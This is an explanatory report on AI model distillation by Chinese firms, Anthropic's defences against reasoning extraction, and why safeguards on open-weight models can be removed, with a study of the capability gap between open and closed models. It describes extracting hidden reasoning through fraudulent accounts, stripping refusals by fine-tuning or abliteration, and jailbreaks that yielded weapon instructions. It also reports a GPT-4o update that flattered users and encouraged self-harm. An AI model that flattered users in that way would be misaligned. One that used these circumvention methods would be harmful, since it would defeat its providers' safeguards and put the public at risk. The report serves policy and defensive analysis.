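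Distillation originally had a narrower meaning. In 2015 Geoffrey Hinton, Oriol Vinyals and Jeff Dean described a method in which the student learns to match the probabilities the teacher gives to every possible next word. If the teacher rates "doctor" at 70% and "nurse" at 20%, the student learns both figures. A customer of a closed model usually sees only the word the model chose. Nathan Lambert, who worked on Ai2's Olmo 3, explains in Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* that distillation through an API therefore means training on synthetic data, which is text written by a model.

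A teacher model can also grade a student model's answers. Anthropic says that DeepSeek had Claude grade answers against a list of criteria. DeepSeek could then use the grades as rewards in reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training reinforces the behaviour that scored well.

### What distillation transfers, and why it is cheaper

Distillation can quickly improve a particular skill, especially one that the student's developer has no training programme for. Anthropic's experiments suggest that other skills improve too, so a student trained on a frontier model's answers can gain dangerous abilities in biology or hacking even if few of the answers concern those subjects. The teacher's safeguards do not carry over, so the student's developer has to add its own.

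The student does not receive the teacher's weights, architecture or training data. Its developer still needs a capable pre-trained model to start from, and Lambert notes that a teacher's answers sometimes make a student worse. Distillation is also limited in reinforcement learning, where the student has to learn from its own attempts. Generating those attempts takes most of the computing, so the developer needs its own chips.

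Distillation saves money because the teacher model's developer has already paid to find good answers. A model learning a hard task by itself may fail many times before it succeeds, but a student model can start from the teacher's successes. Distillation also eases a shortage of chips, because the teacher runs on someone else's chips. Lambert argues that a Chinese company can gain access to an API it is barred from using far more easily than it can smuggle in tens of thousands of chips.

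People disagree about how far distillation can take a developer. In a July 2026 post on Anthropic's website, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that distillation could bring China within a few months of the American frontier but could not close the gap. Lambert thinks a student model can occasionally overtake its teacher. Anthropic's mid-sized Sonnet was once ahead of the larger Opus, which Lambert attributes largely to distillation from Opus. But Lambert doubts that distillation is crucial to the Chinese companies' progress.

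### The evidence of distillation on an industrial scale

In February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of conducting more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributed over 13 million of these to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek. It identified the companies from internet addresses, technical data attached to the requests and, in some cases, reports from other companies. Some of the data matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half of its traffic to that model within 24 hours. According to Just Security, OpenAI told a congressional committee the same month that DeepSeek employees had bypassed its access restrictions to collect outputs.

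The number of exchanges does not measure how much the companies gained. Lambert considers DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges too few to matter. He estimates that Moonshot's and MiniMax's exchanges together contained 150 to 400 billion tokens, the short pieces of text that models process. Ai2 fine-tuned Olmo 3 on about 20 billion tokens, so Moonshot and MiniMax had enough to improve a model meaningfully if they used the data well.

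In September Anthropic reported larger campaigns.

| Company | Exchanges with Claude | Main activity, according to Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | Over 151 million, May to July 2026 | Made Claude write out its reasoning and trained Qwen models on it |
| Moonshot | Over 23 million, May to July | Passed some Kimi customers' requests to Claude, saved replies and extracted reasoning |
| DeepSeek | Over 12.1 million, 14 days in July | Did the same with some of its own customers' requests |
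| Zhipu | Over 3.4 million, 17 days in June and July | Collected Claude's reasoning and used Claude to clean it for training |
| Xiaomi | Over 400,000, 20 days in March and April | Replayed its customers' sessions through Claude to produce training data |

These total about 190 million exchanges, although not all of them became training examples. Anthropic also says SenseTime, another Chinese company, bought records of conversations with Claude from data vendors, and that MiniMax set up a proxy service through a shell company.

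Moonshot forwarded its own customers' requests to Claude, while the customers thought that Kimi was answering them. In one ten-day period, it forwarded almost 300,000 requests through 5,380 fraudulent accounts. One came from a user who Anthropic thinks probably has links with the Chinese military, and who wanted help analysing surveillance footage of a single person. Anthropic bars such users from Claude, but neither Anthropic nor the user knew that Moonshot was giving this one access.

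### The accusation over Kimi K3, and China's reply

Moonshot launched Kimi K3 on 16 July. Within a week, Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, accused the company of distilling Fable 5 on a large scale (Chow, 2026, *Trump tech official accuses China's Moonshot AI of stealing from Anthropic*). The White House also alleged that Moonshot had improperly used Nvidia chips to create Kimi K3, according to Semafor's *US says China's Moonshot stole from Anthropic*.

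Anthropic's September report supports part of this accusation, since it describes Moonshot extracting Claude's reasoning for training in the months around the launch. But most of the customer requests that Moonshot relayed in those ten days went to Opus models, and Zhipu is the only company the report describes targeting Fable. Fable 5 had also been public for only about five weeks when Moonshot launched K3, which was enough time for fine-tuning but hardly enough to pre-train a model of that size. Fable's answers could therefore account for only part of K3's ability.

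China's Ministry of Commerce replied on 27 July in *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question about the United States* (2026). The ministry said the accusations lacked evidence and a legal basis, and did not account for how quickly Chinese models followed American ones or how some already led the world. It also called the accusations a double standard, saying many American companies had distilled Chinese models. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, which translated the statement, notes that the ministry denied that Chinese companies had distilled American models while arguing that the practice was widespread in both countries.

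Distillation is possible even when the gap between releases is short, since MiniMax needed only a day to switch to a new version of Claude. The ministry named no American company that had distilled a Chinese model. Any company that distilled DeepSeek's R1 had permission, because the model's MIT licence sets no conditions on outputs. Claude's terms, by contrast, forbid customers to train competing models.

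The argument that distillation is ordinary is more convincing. Anthropic calls it a legitimate method, which AI companies routinely use to make smaller versions of their own models. Lambert describes synthetic data as perhaps the most useful tool in an AI researcher's daily work, and says that training on other companies' models is also common. In 2022 and 2023, academics and small American developers worried that this broke the providers' terms, but Lambert knows of no action against the smaller ones. So providers tolerated some of the conduct they now condemn. Their complaint against the Chinese companies is stronger because of the scale of the distillation, the false identities, and the stolen cards and keys.

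### Contract, trade secrets and copyright

American officials describe distillation as theft of intellectual property, but a provider could bring several separate legal claims. Breach of contract is the simplest, because the terms expressly forbid training competing models and reselling access. But the provider must show that the defendant accepted the terms. A reseller may have opened the account, and a company that bought saved conversations, as Anthropic says SenseTime did, may never have agreed to them. Even if the provider won, it could struggle to collect damages in China. A defendant could also argue, as Google did against Genius, that copyright law displaces a contract claim over text that the claimant does not own. The provider's best answer is that the customer promised not to use the service in a certain way, which is more than a promise not to copy.

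A trade secret is valuable information that its owner takes reasonable steps to keep secret. US federal law forbids obtaining one by misrepresentation but allows reverse engineering, or working out how a product works by studying it. An answer that any customer can read is hardly secret. Claude's hidden reasoning is more likely to qualify, because Anthropic encrypts it and the companies allegedly used tricks to extract it. The scale of collection may also matter. In *Compulife v. Newman* (2020), a federal appeals court held that using a program to gather huge numbers of insurance quotes could be misappropriation, even though anyone could look up a single quote.

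Copyright is the weakest of these claims. The student's developer copies the teacher's answers, not its weights, and American law requires a human author for copyright. The provider has also given customers any rights it had in those answers. A distiller could cite Anthropic's defence in *Bartz v. Anthropic* (2025), in which a federal judge ruled that training Claude on lawfully bought books was fair use. Paying with stolen cards or using stolen API keys is a crime whether or not the output has legal protection.

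### Sanctions that have not followed

In April 2026 Kratsios accused China of taking American laboratories' intellectual property on an "industrial scale", and the State Department began raising the matter with other governments. In July the Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said the administration could sanction Chinese AI companies if it found they had committed theft through distillation. The FBI has since accused Alibaba of copying Anthropic's technology. Yet by 18 November the United States had neither restricted nor punished any Chinese AI company, according to NDTV's *Trump Administration Weighs Forcing US Firms To Disclose Chinese AI use*. Officials were discussing a milder plan to make American companies disclose which Chinese models they use.

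### Anthropic's countermeasures

Without sanctions, American providers have relied mainly on their own defences. Anthropic has concentrated on protecting Claude's reasoning, which distillers value more than the final answers. Claude normally shows a summary of its reasoning and returns a coded reference to the full text, so that it can continue that reasoning later in the conversation. Anthropic says that Moonshot and DeepSeek saved these references, opened new sessions and got Claude to turn them back into the full text.

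Anthropic has since restricted the use of its models' reasoning. API accounts created since 31 August cannot edit earlier parts of a conversation with Fable 5.1 or Opus 5.5, and older models with weaker protection can no longer read the newer models' reasoning, according to KultureGeek's *Anthropic dit avoir réduit de 90 à 99 % les attaques*. With Sonnet 5.5, only the organisation that made a request can use the resulting reasoning. A two-stage filter blocks attempts to extract the reasoning. Anthropic also looks for accounts that act together, and has banned tens of thousands of them, some within two hours of a campaign starting.

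On 12 October Anthropic announced that distillers were extracting 90% to 99% less reasoning than before, and that its filter wrongly blocked fewer than 0.1% of legitimate requests, according to The Straits Times' *New safeguards sharply reduce AI distillation attacks*. Clubic's *Anthropic pense avoir trouvé comment protéger Claude de ses copieurs* points out that since 24 September Anthropic has charged for some blocked requests to make repeated attempts expensive, so a legitimate customer may pay for a request that was wrongly blocked. Anthropic says it has also turned away trillions of tokens of paid traffic.

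The reduction covers only reasoning taken from Anthropic's own service. Distillers can still train on final answers or go to another provider. Zhipu gave up trying to extract hacking skills from Fable because of its safeguards, then turned to Opus 4.6 and another American company's leading model, which its staff considered less well protected. Anthropic does not know how long its new defences will keep working.

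Anthropic has seen no attempts to distil Mythos 5 or Mythos Preview, which it does not offer to the general public. Lambert says a provider could protect any model by offering it only inside its own products, but does not expect any leading company to give up its API soon, because customers expect one.

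## Why safeguards on released weights can be removed, and what resists removal

Anthropic could tighten Claude's defences against distillation within weeks because Claude runs on machines that Anthropic controls. The developer of an open-weight model has to finish its safeguards before release. Anyone who downloads the weights can then alter those safeguards, and no known method prevents this. In tests, models trained without dangerous material have resisted tampering far longer than models trained to refuse requests for it or to forget it, but the evidence is stronger for biology than for hacking.

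### Why trained refusals come off

Post-training that teaches a model to refuse requests changes how it responds but leaves most of what it learned in pre-training in place. A model that refuses to explain how to make a nerve agent may still hold the explanation in its weights.

Post-training teaches a model to refuse by adjusting its weights, and someone who holds the weights can adjust them again to remove the refusals. This takes far less training than teaching the model a new subject, because the weights already contain the knowledge. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, report that a few dozen steps of hostile fine-tuning have repeatedly undone safety training. A step is one adjustment of the weights after a small batch of examples.

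Another technique, abliteration, alters a model so that it stops refusing requests of any kind. A search for "abliterated" on Hugging Face returns more than 8,000 models, according to CBS News. Tech Against Terrorism, which works against terrorist use of the internet, included such models in a benchmark pilot, and CTC Sentinel (2026) reports that they had almost no guardrails left.

Safeguards can also weaken by accident. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), a guide from the Chinese developer Z.ai and the safety organisation Concordia AI, warns that fine-tuning on common, harmless data can make a model less likely to refuse harmful requests. A hospital that adapts a model to its own medical notes could weaken its safeguards without noticing.

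The *International AI Safety Report 2026* points out that many users have neither the skill nor the motive to remove safeguards. But one skilled person can remove them and share the modified model with everyone else. Hardware is a more lasting obstacle. Few people have the equipment to run or fine-tune the largest models, so Tse and colleagues expect the risk from those models to come mainly from well-resourced groups.

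Some models will help an attacker even with their safeguards intact. Britain's AI Security Institute and CAISI, the American government's centre for testing AI models, asked Kimi K3 to carry out offensive cyber operations and to develop exploits, which are programs that take advantage of software flaws. Its safeguards did not stop it from attempting either.

### Why filters stay behind

A closed provider runs its filters on its own servers, separate from the model's weights. Some developers also publish filters, such as Alibaba's Qwen3Guard, IBM's Granite Guardian and Nvidia's NemoGuard. Casper and colleagues consider these tools valuable but trivial to disable, since whoever runs the model decides whether to use them.

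A bank that offers customers a chatbot has good reason to use a filter, and a hosting company can put one around every model it sells. These filters prevent accidents and casual misuse, but they don't stop someone who wants a harmful answer and runs the model without them.

### OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss

Before releasing gpt-oss in August 2025, OpenAI assumed that someone would remove the model's safeguards and measured what the model could do without them. Its researchers fine-tuned gpt-oss to be as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity. For biology, they trained it on tasks related to creating biological threats and let it browse the web. For cybersecurity, they trained it on capture-the-flag contests, in which players break into practice systems to find a hidden piece of text.

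The altered gpt-oss still performed worse than o3, a closed model that OpenAI had rated below its "High" danger level in both fields. The altered model may have been slightly more capable in biology than existing open-weight models, but it did not advance much beyond them. These results contributed to OpenAI's decision to publish the weights.

The hostile fine-tuning test supported releasing gpt-oss because the model was not very capable, not because its safeguards held. A stronger model could fail the same test, and open-weight models have improved a great deal since. Even so, Casper and colleagues knew of no other frontier open-weight model whose developer had reported such a test before release.

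### Leaving dangerous material out of training

A developer can try to keep dangerous knowledge out of the weights, so that it isn't there to recover if safeguards are removed. Kyle O'Brien and colleagues tested this in their 2025 study *Deep Ignorance*. They trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, some on data from which an automated filter had removed text about biological threats. The filtering used less than 1% as much computing as the training.

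The filtered models contained much less information about these threats. They also resisted attempts to restore it through up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 300 million tokens of relevant text. An attacker has to find the missing material and train the model on it, which is harder than changing the model's behaviour to undo a refusal.

It is unclear how much this would hinder a determined attacker. Casper and colleagues note that even thousands of training steps may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars. Obtaining suitable training text may be harder, but nobody knows how much harder.

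Filtering also cannot stop a model from using information it is given later. When the researchers gave a filtered model a textbook or scientific paper containing the answer, it could still answer questions about biological threats. Anyone can connect an open-weight model to a search engine that could supply such material. A model without the filtered knowledge might search badly, much as a novice searches less well than an expert, but Casper and colleagues knew of no direct test of this in large models.

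The effectiveness of filtering training data varies with the subject and the filter. OpenAI's researchers found one form of filtering ineffective for gpt-oss. Casper and colleagues conclude from the studies so far that removing a whole field of science can provide lasting protection, but removing a narrow scientific topic or examples of toxic language does not. A broad filter can also remove useful material. The one in *Deep Ignorance* discarded many harmless documents that a developer might have wanted for teaching a model ordinary biology.

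### What Moonshot removed from Kimi K3.1 Pro

Hacking is harder to filter out than virology because it relies on the same skills as ordinary programming. In October 2026 Moonshot published a measurement of filtering's effect on a very large model.

K3.1 Pro is Kimi K3 with much more post-training, according to Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog*. The model became steadily better at finding and exploiting software flaws as this training increased. Moonshot traced the improvement to security material in its general training data and security tasks in its reinforcement learning (Maier, 2026, *Kimi K3.1 Pro*). The company removed both from the version it planned to publish and kept the general coding tasks.

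Moonshot then compared the released version with one trained without the cuts. Its in-house test uses recently disclosed flaws in real software, such as the Linux kernel, with the usual protections switched on. The model receives the source code, the compiled program and a short hint, and must make the program run code of the attacker's choosing. The version without the cuts succeeded on 90.5% of tasks within three attempts, and the released version on 81%.

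The table also includes other models' scores, taken from Constantin (2026), *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, and ITHome's *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜*. ExploitBench is a separate hacking benchmark.

| Model | Moonshot's in-house test | ExploitBench |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% | – |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro without the cuts | 90.5% | – |
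| Kimi K3.1 Pro as released | 81.0% | 74.7 |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash (open-weight) | 85.7% | – |
| GLM-5.3 (Z.ai, open-weight) | 57.1% | 54.4 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 (closed) | – | 83.0 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (closed) | – | 91.0 |
| GPT-6 Astra (closed) | – | 100 |

The cuts doubled the share of tasks the model failed, from 9.5% to 19%. But they removed only about a sixth of its improvement over K3, so someone who downloads K3.1 Pro still gets a much better hacking tool than K3.

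Moonshot wanted only to ensure that its open weights did not "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability", as The Indian Express' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* quotes the company. All three closed models scored higher on ExploitBench, which fits this aim. But as closed models improve, this standard would let Moonshot publish ever more capable hacking models, whatever harm they could do.

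The comparison also didn't test tampering. It measured the model as Moonshot released it, so it doesn't show how quickly fine-tuning could restore the lost 9.5 points. *Deep Ignorance* is a poor guide here because it filtered the data from the start of training, whereas Moonshot made its cuts in later stages, when the model could already solve a third of the tasks.

### Training a model to resist tampering

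Pre-training is expensive, so developers would prefer a defence they could add to a finished model. One such defence is "unlearning", in which they train the model further to remove its knowledge of a subject. Some versions also simulate an attacker's fine-tuning during this training and adjust the weights so that the attack has little effect.

The developers of these methods often report that their models withstand thousands or tens of thousands of hostile examples, but other researchers defeat the same methods much sooner. The best result in these outside tests is several hundred steps, according to both Casper and colleagues and *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026). Methods that last longer tend to damage the model's general knowledge and fluency.

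An experiment from July 2026 suggests that unlearning is so fragile because it suppresses knowledge without removing it. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) compared filtered models with models that had unlearned the same subjects through a method called MaxEnt. After fine-tuning on malicious data, the MaxEnt models recovered almost to the level of a model trained on everything, while the filtered models stayed well behind.

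Other researchers have tried to teach models false information about dangerous procedures, so that they would give useless instructions even if their refusals were removed. So far, models have not reliably kept to the false information across different questions, and the training can cause errors in related subjects.

### Modules that a developer can delete

Filtering leaves a model with the same gaps for every user. A developer that wanted to offer advanced virology knowledge to a vaccine laboratory and withhold it from everyone else would have to train two models. Roland and colleagues, most of whom work at the American company AE Studio, developed a cheaper method with Anthropic called GRAM (gradient-routed auxiliary modules).

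For each risky subject, GRAM adds a small group of extra units, called a module, to every layer of the network. When the model trains on general text, it learns in the usual way. When it trains on virology, it can use its general knowledge to predict the text, but the training mostly adjusts the virology module and often freezes the general weights. Knowledge of virology therefore collects in the module, and the developer can later remove most of it by deleting the module.

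The researchers first tried this on two million children's stories labelled by topic. With one topic's module deleted, a 26-million-parameter model performed almost the same as a model that had never seen stories on that topic. They then trained an 800-million-parameter model on 16 billion tokens of general text and about 40 million tokens for each of four subjects: virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and specialised code. Deleting a module worked nearly as well as filtering and left general performance close to that of a model trained on all the data. Deletion also resisted malicious fine-tuning about as well as filtering did.

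One GRAM model with four modules can take 16 forms, depending on which modules the developer keeps, whereas producing all 16 by filtering would require 16 training runs. GRAM also did better than filtering when the researchers removed the labels from half the data. The virology module still tended to absorb unlabelled virology text, which a filter would let through to the whole model.

Finally, they trained models at seven sizes, from 50 million to 5 billion parameters. They compared each one with an unrestricted model of the same size, finding how far through its training that model had been when it predicted virology text equally well. By this measure, larger models lost more when the module was deleted and recovered less under fine-tuning. But in absolute terms, the larger models still had more virology knowledge after deletion than the smaller ones did.

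A developer could use GRAM to publish a model without its risky modules and offer the full model to vetted customers as a service. The developer would have to delete the modules before release, because switched-off modules would still be in the file. In his July 2026 post for Anthropic, Dario Amodei named modular training as a possible way to make open-weight models safer.

The method is far from ready for that. Kimi K3 has 560 times as many parameters as the largest GRAM model. Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* says that no Claude model uses GRAM and that the company is unsure whether any will. The researchers measured how well the models predicted text, which is only a rough guide to whether they could help someone carry out a task. They have not yet worked out how to turn a GRAM model into an assistant that follows instructions. Some dangerous skills may also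 be so closely tied to general knowledge that no method can separate them, and Moonshot's result suggests that hacking could be one of them.

### Tracing models after release

Tracing can help investigators identify which model someone used and where it came from, though it cannot stop misuse. A developer can hide a mark in the weights, such as a pattern in the numbers or an unusual response to a particular prompt. Researchers can also compare two sets of weights to determine whether one model descends from the other. In the Cursor case, a user recognised Kimi K2.5 from a label that Cursor could have changed. A statistical test would be harder to evade, but most such tests need both sets of weights, and Cursor had not published its own.

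Fine-tuning a model, compressing it or merging it with another can make the marks now used to identify it undetectable. Comparing the weights of two models takes little compute, but Casper and colleagues estimate that tracing which models on Hugging Face were derived from which would take millions of comparisons. Existing methods also work poorly on merged and distilled models.

Labels on a model's output are an even weaker safeguard. The provider of a closed image generator can label every picture the generator produces, but the user of an open-weight model controls the program that would add the label and can leave it out. Tse and colleagues therefore expect disinformation and deepfakes to become harder to trace.

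Cryptographic proofs could one day let a developer show that it excluded certain data from training without revealing the rest. They currently need far too much computing power for a large model.

### Unsolved problems and weak incentives

Casper and colleagues list 16 open technical problems. The most basic is whether developers can ever build in enough resistance to matter, given how few resources an attack takes. Researchers also don't know when a model can work out dangerous knowledge from the harmless text that a filter lets through. If larger models can often do this, filtering will become less effective as models grow.

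Testing is also incomplete. Most studies try to break safeguards by fine-tuning, but other changes to a model can also weaken them, and a defence that withstands one kind of attack may fail against another. No test suite covers the full range of attacks, and even a good one would be expensive to run on the thousands of altered models in circulation.

Developers have little commercial reason to solve these problems. A company that filters its data pays for the work and may end up with a less capable model, while most of the benefit goes to people who are not its customers. Moonshot's cuts, for example, left K3.1 Pro behind DeepSeek's open-weight model on Moonshot's own test. Casper and colleagues add that research on safeguards is a risky investment, because even a successful method will resist only a certain amount of tampering. Some major developers also use legal terms or technical obstacles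 to discourage outside researchers from testing their safeguards.

Casper and colleagues looked for signs of such work in the documentation of ten widely downloaded open-weight models from 2025, one model or family per developer. Six developers mentioned selecting training data for safety, some in only a sentence or two. Only gpt-oss came with a report on tampering tests. No developer mentioned training a model to resist tampering, releasing it in stages or tracing it afterwards. Developers may have done more than they wrote down, and the survey stopped in October 2025.

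Some companies have done more since then. Tencent, the Chinese owner of WeChat, reduced the hacking abilities of its Hy4 model before releasing it in November 2026, and Alibaba withheld the weights of its latest flagship, according to Ding and Anderson's *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban*. Both steps followed a Chinese government proposal to restrict exports of AI hacking tools, which gave companies a reason to limit their models that the market had not. Moonshot probably acted without this pressure, since the proposal appeared only about a week before the company launched K3.1 Pro.

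### How closed models compare

Closed models have weak safeguards too. Users can jailbreak them by finding a prompt that gets a model to answer a request it should refuse. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) acknowledges that jailbreaks still work on heavily protected closed models. Researchers have also used providers' fine-tuning services to weaken closed models' safeguards.

Mindgard, a company that tests the security of AI systems, jailbroke Moonshot's open-weight Kimi K2.6 by manipulating its instructions. CBS News reports that the model gave directions for making bombs and sarin, and then wrote instructions for a second assistant with even fewer limits. Mindgard alerted Moonshot and received no reply. Moonshot could block the method in its own service, but every downloaded copy would remain vulnerable.

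In April 2025, outside testers found that an update to GPT-4o, a closed OpenAI model, made it flatter users and encourage self-harm. OpenAI returned everyone to an earlier version. It could not have done this with gpt-oss, its open-weight model, because users have their own copies. People were downloading gpt-oss more than three million times a month from Hugging Face alone.

A closed provider can also suspend an abuser, though this may only cause a delay. The operator whom Anthropic banned over the chikungunya request returned within days, but had to find new accounts and risk detection again. Someone with a downloaded model faces neither problem.

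Open-weight models can also make closed ones less secure. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, attackers may be able to find flaws in a closed model by studying a similar open-weight one. Searching the closed model directly would be harder because the provider monitors its use. Once the provider discovers an attack, it can fix the flaw in its own model.

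## How far open models trail closed ones, and why the gap matters

The most capable models have usually been closed. The gap is the time an open-weight model takes to match a closed model's capability, and most estimates from 2026 put it at three to eight months. The gap matters because someone who strips the safeguards from an open-weight model gets only what that model can do. In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026), Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) treats the gap in hacking skills as time for defenders to fix weaknesses, using the best closed models, before attackers get the same skills without safeguards.

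### How researchers measure the gap

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures an open model's lag as the time between the first day a publicly available closed model scored as high and the day the open model's weights became public. The scores come from the Artificial Analysis Progress Index, which puts models from different years on one scale. For example, Claude Fable 5.1 reached the level of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 1 September 2026, and Moonshot published K3.1 Pro's weights on 4 November, a lag of 64 days. The lag would be 52 days if it were measured to K3.1 Pro's launch on Moonshot's API instead.

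The lag then grows every day until a better open-weight model appears. On 3 December K3.1 Pro still led the open-weight models with 337 points, but it was 93 days behind, and Claude Fable 5.2 had raised the top closed-model score to 368. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, had 323 points and was 177 days behind.

A figure from release day therefore shows the gap at its smallest. The research group Epoch AI avoids this by averaging the gap over every day from 1 January to 28 May 2026. For each day, it took the best open-weight model and found the latest date on which the leading closed model was not significantly better. The average gap was four months. Because scores contain random error, Epoch counted an open-weight model as level with a closed one if it came out ahead in at least 5% of simulated re-runs of the data. When Epoch required the open-weight model to have the higher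 score, the average rose to six months.

In September 2026, Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* put open-weight models 4.4 months behind closed ones, based on the length of the tasks that models complete in half of attempts. Task length is the time a person would need to do the work. For closed models it was doubling every 5.5 months, so they could handle tasks about 2^(4.4/5.5), or 1.74, times as long. If a closed model can handle tasks that take a person 12 hours, the best open-weight model can handle tasks that take about seven.

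Mozilla, which campaigns for open models, also found that open-weight models were doubling faster, every 3.9 months, according to Tom's Hardware. If both rates held, open-weight models would catch up with closed ones in about 11 months. But such forecasts have a poor record. In *Prediction*, Dborin predicted that a frontier open model would come out on 3 December 2026, but on that day Raschka found that the best open model was three months behind.

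### Why the estimates differ

Z.ai released its open-weight model GLM-5.2 on 16 June 2026. How far it trails closed models depends on the test. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) reports that it matched GPT-5.4, a model 3.4 months older, on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index. The American testing centre CAISI (2026) found GLM-5.2's overall abilities similar to those of GPT-5.2, which was six months older, and its hacking skills similar to those of Claude Opus 4.6, which was four months older.

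AISI also found that it matched Opus 4.6 on 70 short hacking tasks. AISI then tested it in a simulated company network of about 20 machines, where a full attack takes 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. It got only about as far as Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older. AISI considers this weaker evidence, because it has few such networks and cannot tell whether a model stalled because it lacked hacking skill or because it lost track of a long plan.

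Developers can also train their models on the questions in public benchmarks, but not on those in private ones. *How far behind are open models?* compares results on 17 benchmarks and finds that open models trail by four to six months on the public ones and eight to ten months on the private ones. Epoch cites the same problem as one reason its own four-month figure may be too low.

A single benchmark can hide the gap. In August 2026 Z.ai's GLM-5.3 beat Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol on CyberGym, which tests whether models can find known security flaws. It trailed both on ExploitBench, which requires them to develop working attacks, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that Kimi K3 was also well behind the leading American models on ExploitBench. CAISI gave its estimate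 of K3's hacking skills a wide margin of error because the estimate was based only on ExploitBench, which has 41 tasks.

None of these comparisons includes unreleased models. According to Interconnects' *GLM-5.3*, the unreleased models at OpenAI and Anthropic are almost certainly much stronger than those of Z.ai and Moonshot. It adds that the American companies often spend months testing a model before release, while Chinese companies use that time to raise their scores. Suppose Anthropic tests a model for two months and an open-weight model matches it three months after its release. The open developer is then five months behind in ability, but defenders who had to wait for the public release have only three months to prepare.

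| Source | Date | What it compares | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bengio and colleagues | February 2026 | General ability | Under a year |
| CAISI | April 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro, general ability | About 8 months |
| Epoch AI | May 2026 | General ability, average since January | 4 months, or 6 on the stricter test |
| AISI | July 2026 | Hacking | 4 to 7 months |
| Mozilla | September 2026 | Length of tasks | 4.4 months |
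| Epoch AI | October 2026 | Hacking | 6 to 7 months |
| Raschka | 3 December 2026 | General ability | 93 days |

The gap has not shrunk steadily. AISI's figure for hacking was six to ten months through most of 2025 and has since fallen, but Epoch's average for general capability has risen from the three months it reported for 2023 to 2025. *How far behind are open models?* finds that the gap was smallest when DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025. AISI warns that its result does not show whether open-weight models will repeat the jump in hacking skill that two closed models, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, made in April 2026.

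### The two years that Chinese founders describe

Some leaders of Chinese AI companies describe a much larger gap. Cheung and Wang report that DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told investors in May 2026 that China had only 5% of America's computing power and was therefore two years behind. Tang Jie, a co-founder of Zhipu, said in January that the gap in performance and computing might not have narrowed. The four largest American technology companies spent at least $350 billion on AI in 2025, while their Chinese counterparts spent less than $40 billion.

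Liang's figure of two years cannot be right for the models on sale. If China's best model had been two years behind in May 2026, it would have been level with GPT-4o. But Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, released in April 2026, scored about 152 on Epoch's capabilities index, while the November 2024 version of GPT-4o scored 129.

Liang was speaking to investors, who might pay for more chips. The figure makes more sense as a measure of computing capacity. A company with few chips can run fewer experiments and serve fewer customers, even if its best model is only months behind. It can save computing by using methods that others have shown to work and by distilling their models. But if progress comes to depend more on computing than on methods that others can copy, a shortage of chips could widen the gap between released models too.

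### Marginal risk

The gap helps determine a release's marginal risk, the risk it adds beyond that posed by tools people already have. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) applied this idea to open-weight models in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*. They wanted anyone who claims that open models are dangerous to identify the threat, the risk that exists without open models, and the defences already in place. They also wanted evidence that open models add to the risk, an assessment of how easily society can defend itself against the added risk, and a statement of the analysis's assumptions and uncertainty.

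Under this approach, a researcher who shows that a model can explain to someone how to grow a dangerous virus must also test what that person could learn from a search engine or a closed model. Kapoor and colleagues found that existing studies of misuse had usually answered only some of the questions, so the research could not establish how much risk open models added.

In early 2024, open-weight models were well behind closed ones. The research firm SemiAnalysis calculates that they did not catch up with GPT-3.5 Turbo, the model behind the early ChatGPT, until Meta released Llama 3.1 405B that July. A criminal could usually get more help from a closed model, and an open-weight model's main advantage was freedom from monitoring.

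That freedom matters more as open-weight models approach the frontier. If filters and bans keep a criminal from using a closed model's full ability, an open-weight model of similar strength can be the best tool the criminal can use, even if the closed model scores higher. A fair comparison sets an open-weight model against what people can get from closed models despite their providers' defences, and against the other open-weight models they can download.

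Other available models can make any single release look harmless. On Moonshot's own hacking test, Kimi K3.1 Pro scored slightly below DeepSeek's open-weight V4.1-Flash, so Moonshot could reasonably argue that its release added almost no risk. Yet K3.1 Pro solved more than twice as many of the tasks as Kimi K3, which Moonshot had released about three months earlier. Marginal risk is a sound way to judge one release when others are certain to follow, but a poor way to judge a policy that covers all of them, because each developer can point to the release before its own.

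### What blocking a release would buy

Suppose a closed model gains a dangerous hacking skill in month 0. An American company would publish an open-weight model with the same skill in month 5, a Chinese company in month 7 and a company in a third country in month 12. The table shows what restrictions would achieve.

| Who blocks the release | Attackers can download the skill in | Delay |
|---|---|---|
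| Nobody | Month 5 | None |
| The United States only | Month 7 | 2 months |
| China only | Month 5 | None |
| Both | Month 12 | 7 months |

If the United States acts alone, it gains at most two months, and less if someone steals the closed model's weights or gets round its safeguards sooner. This assumes the Chinese company does not need the American weights to build its own model. If it does, blocking them would also slow the Chinese release.

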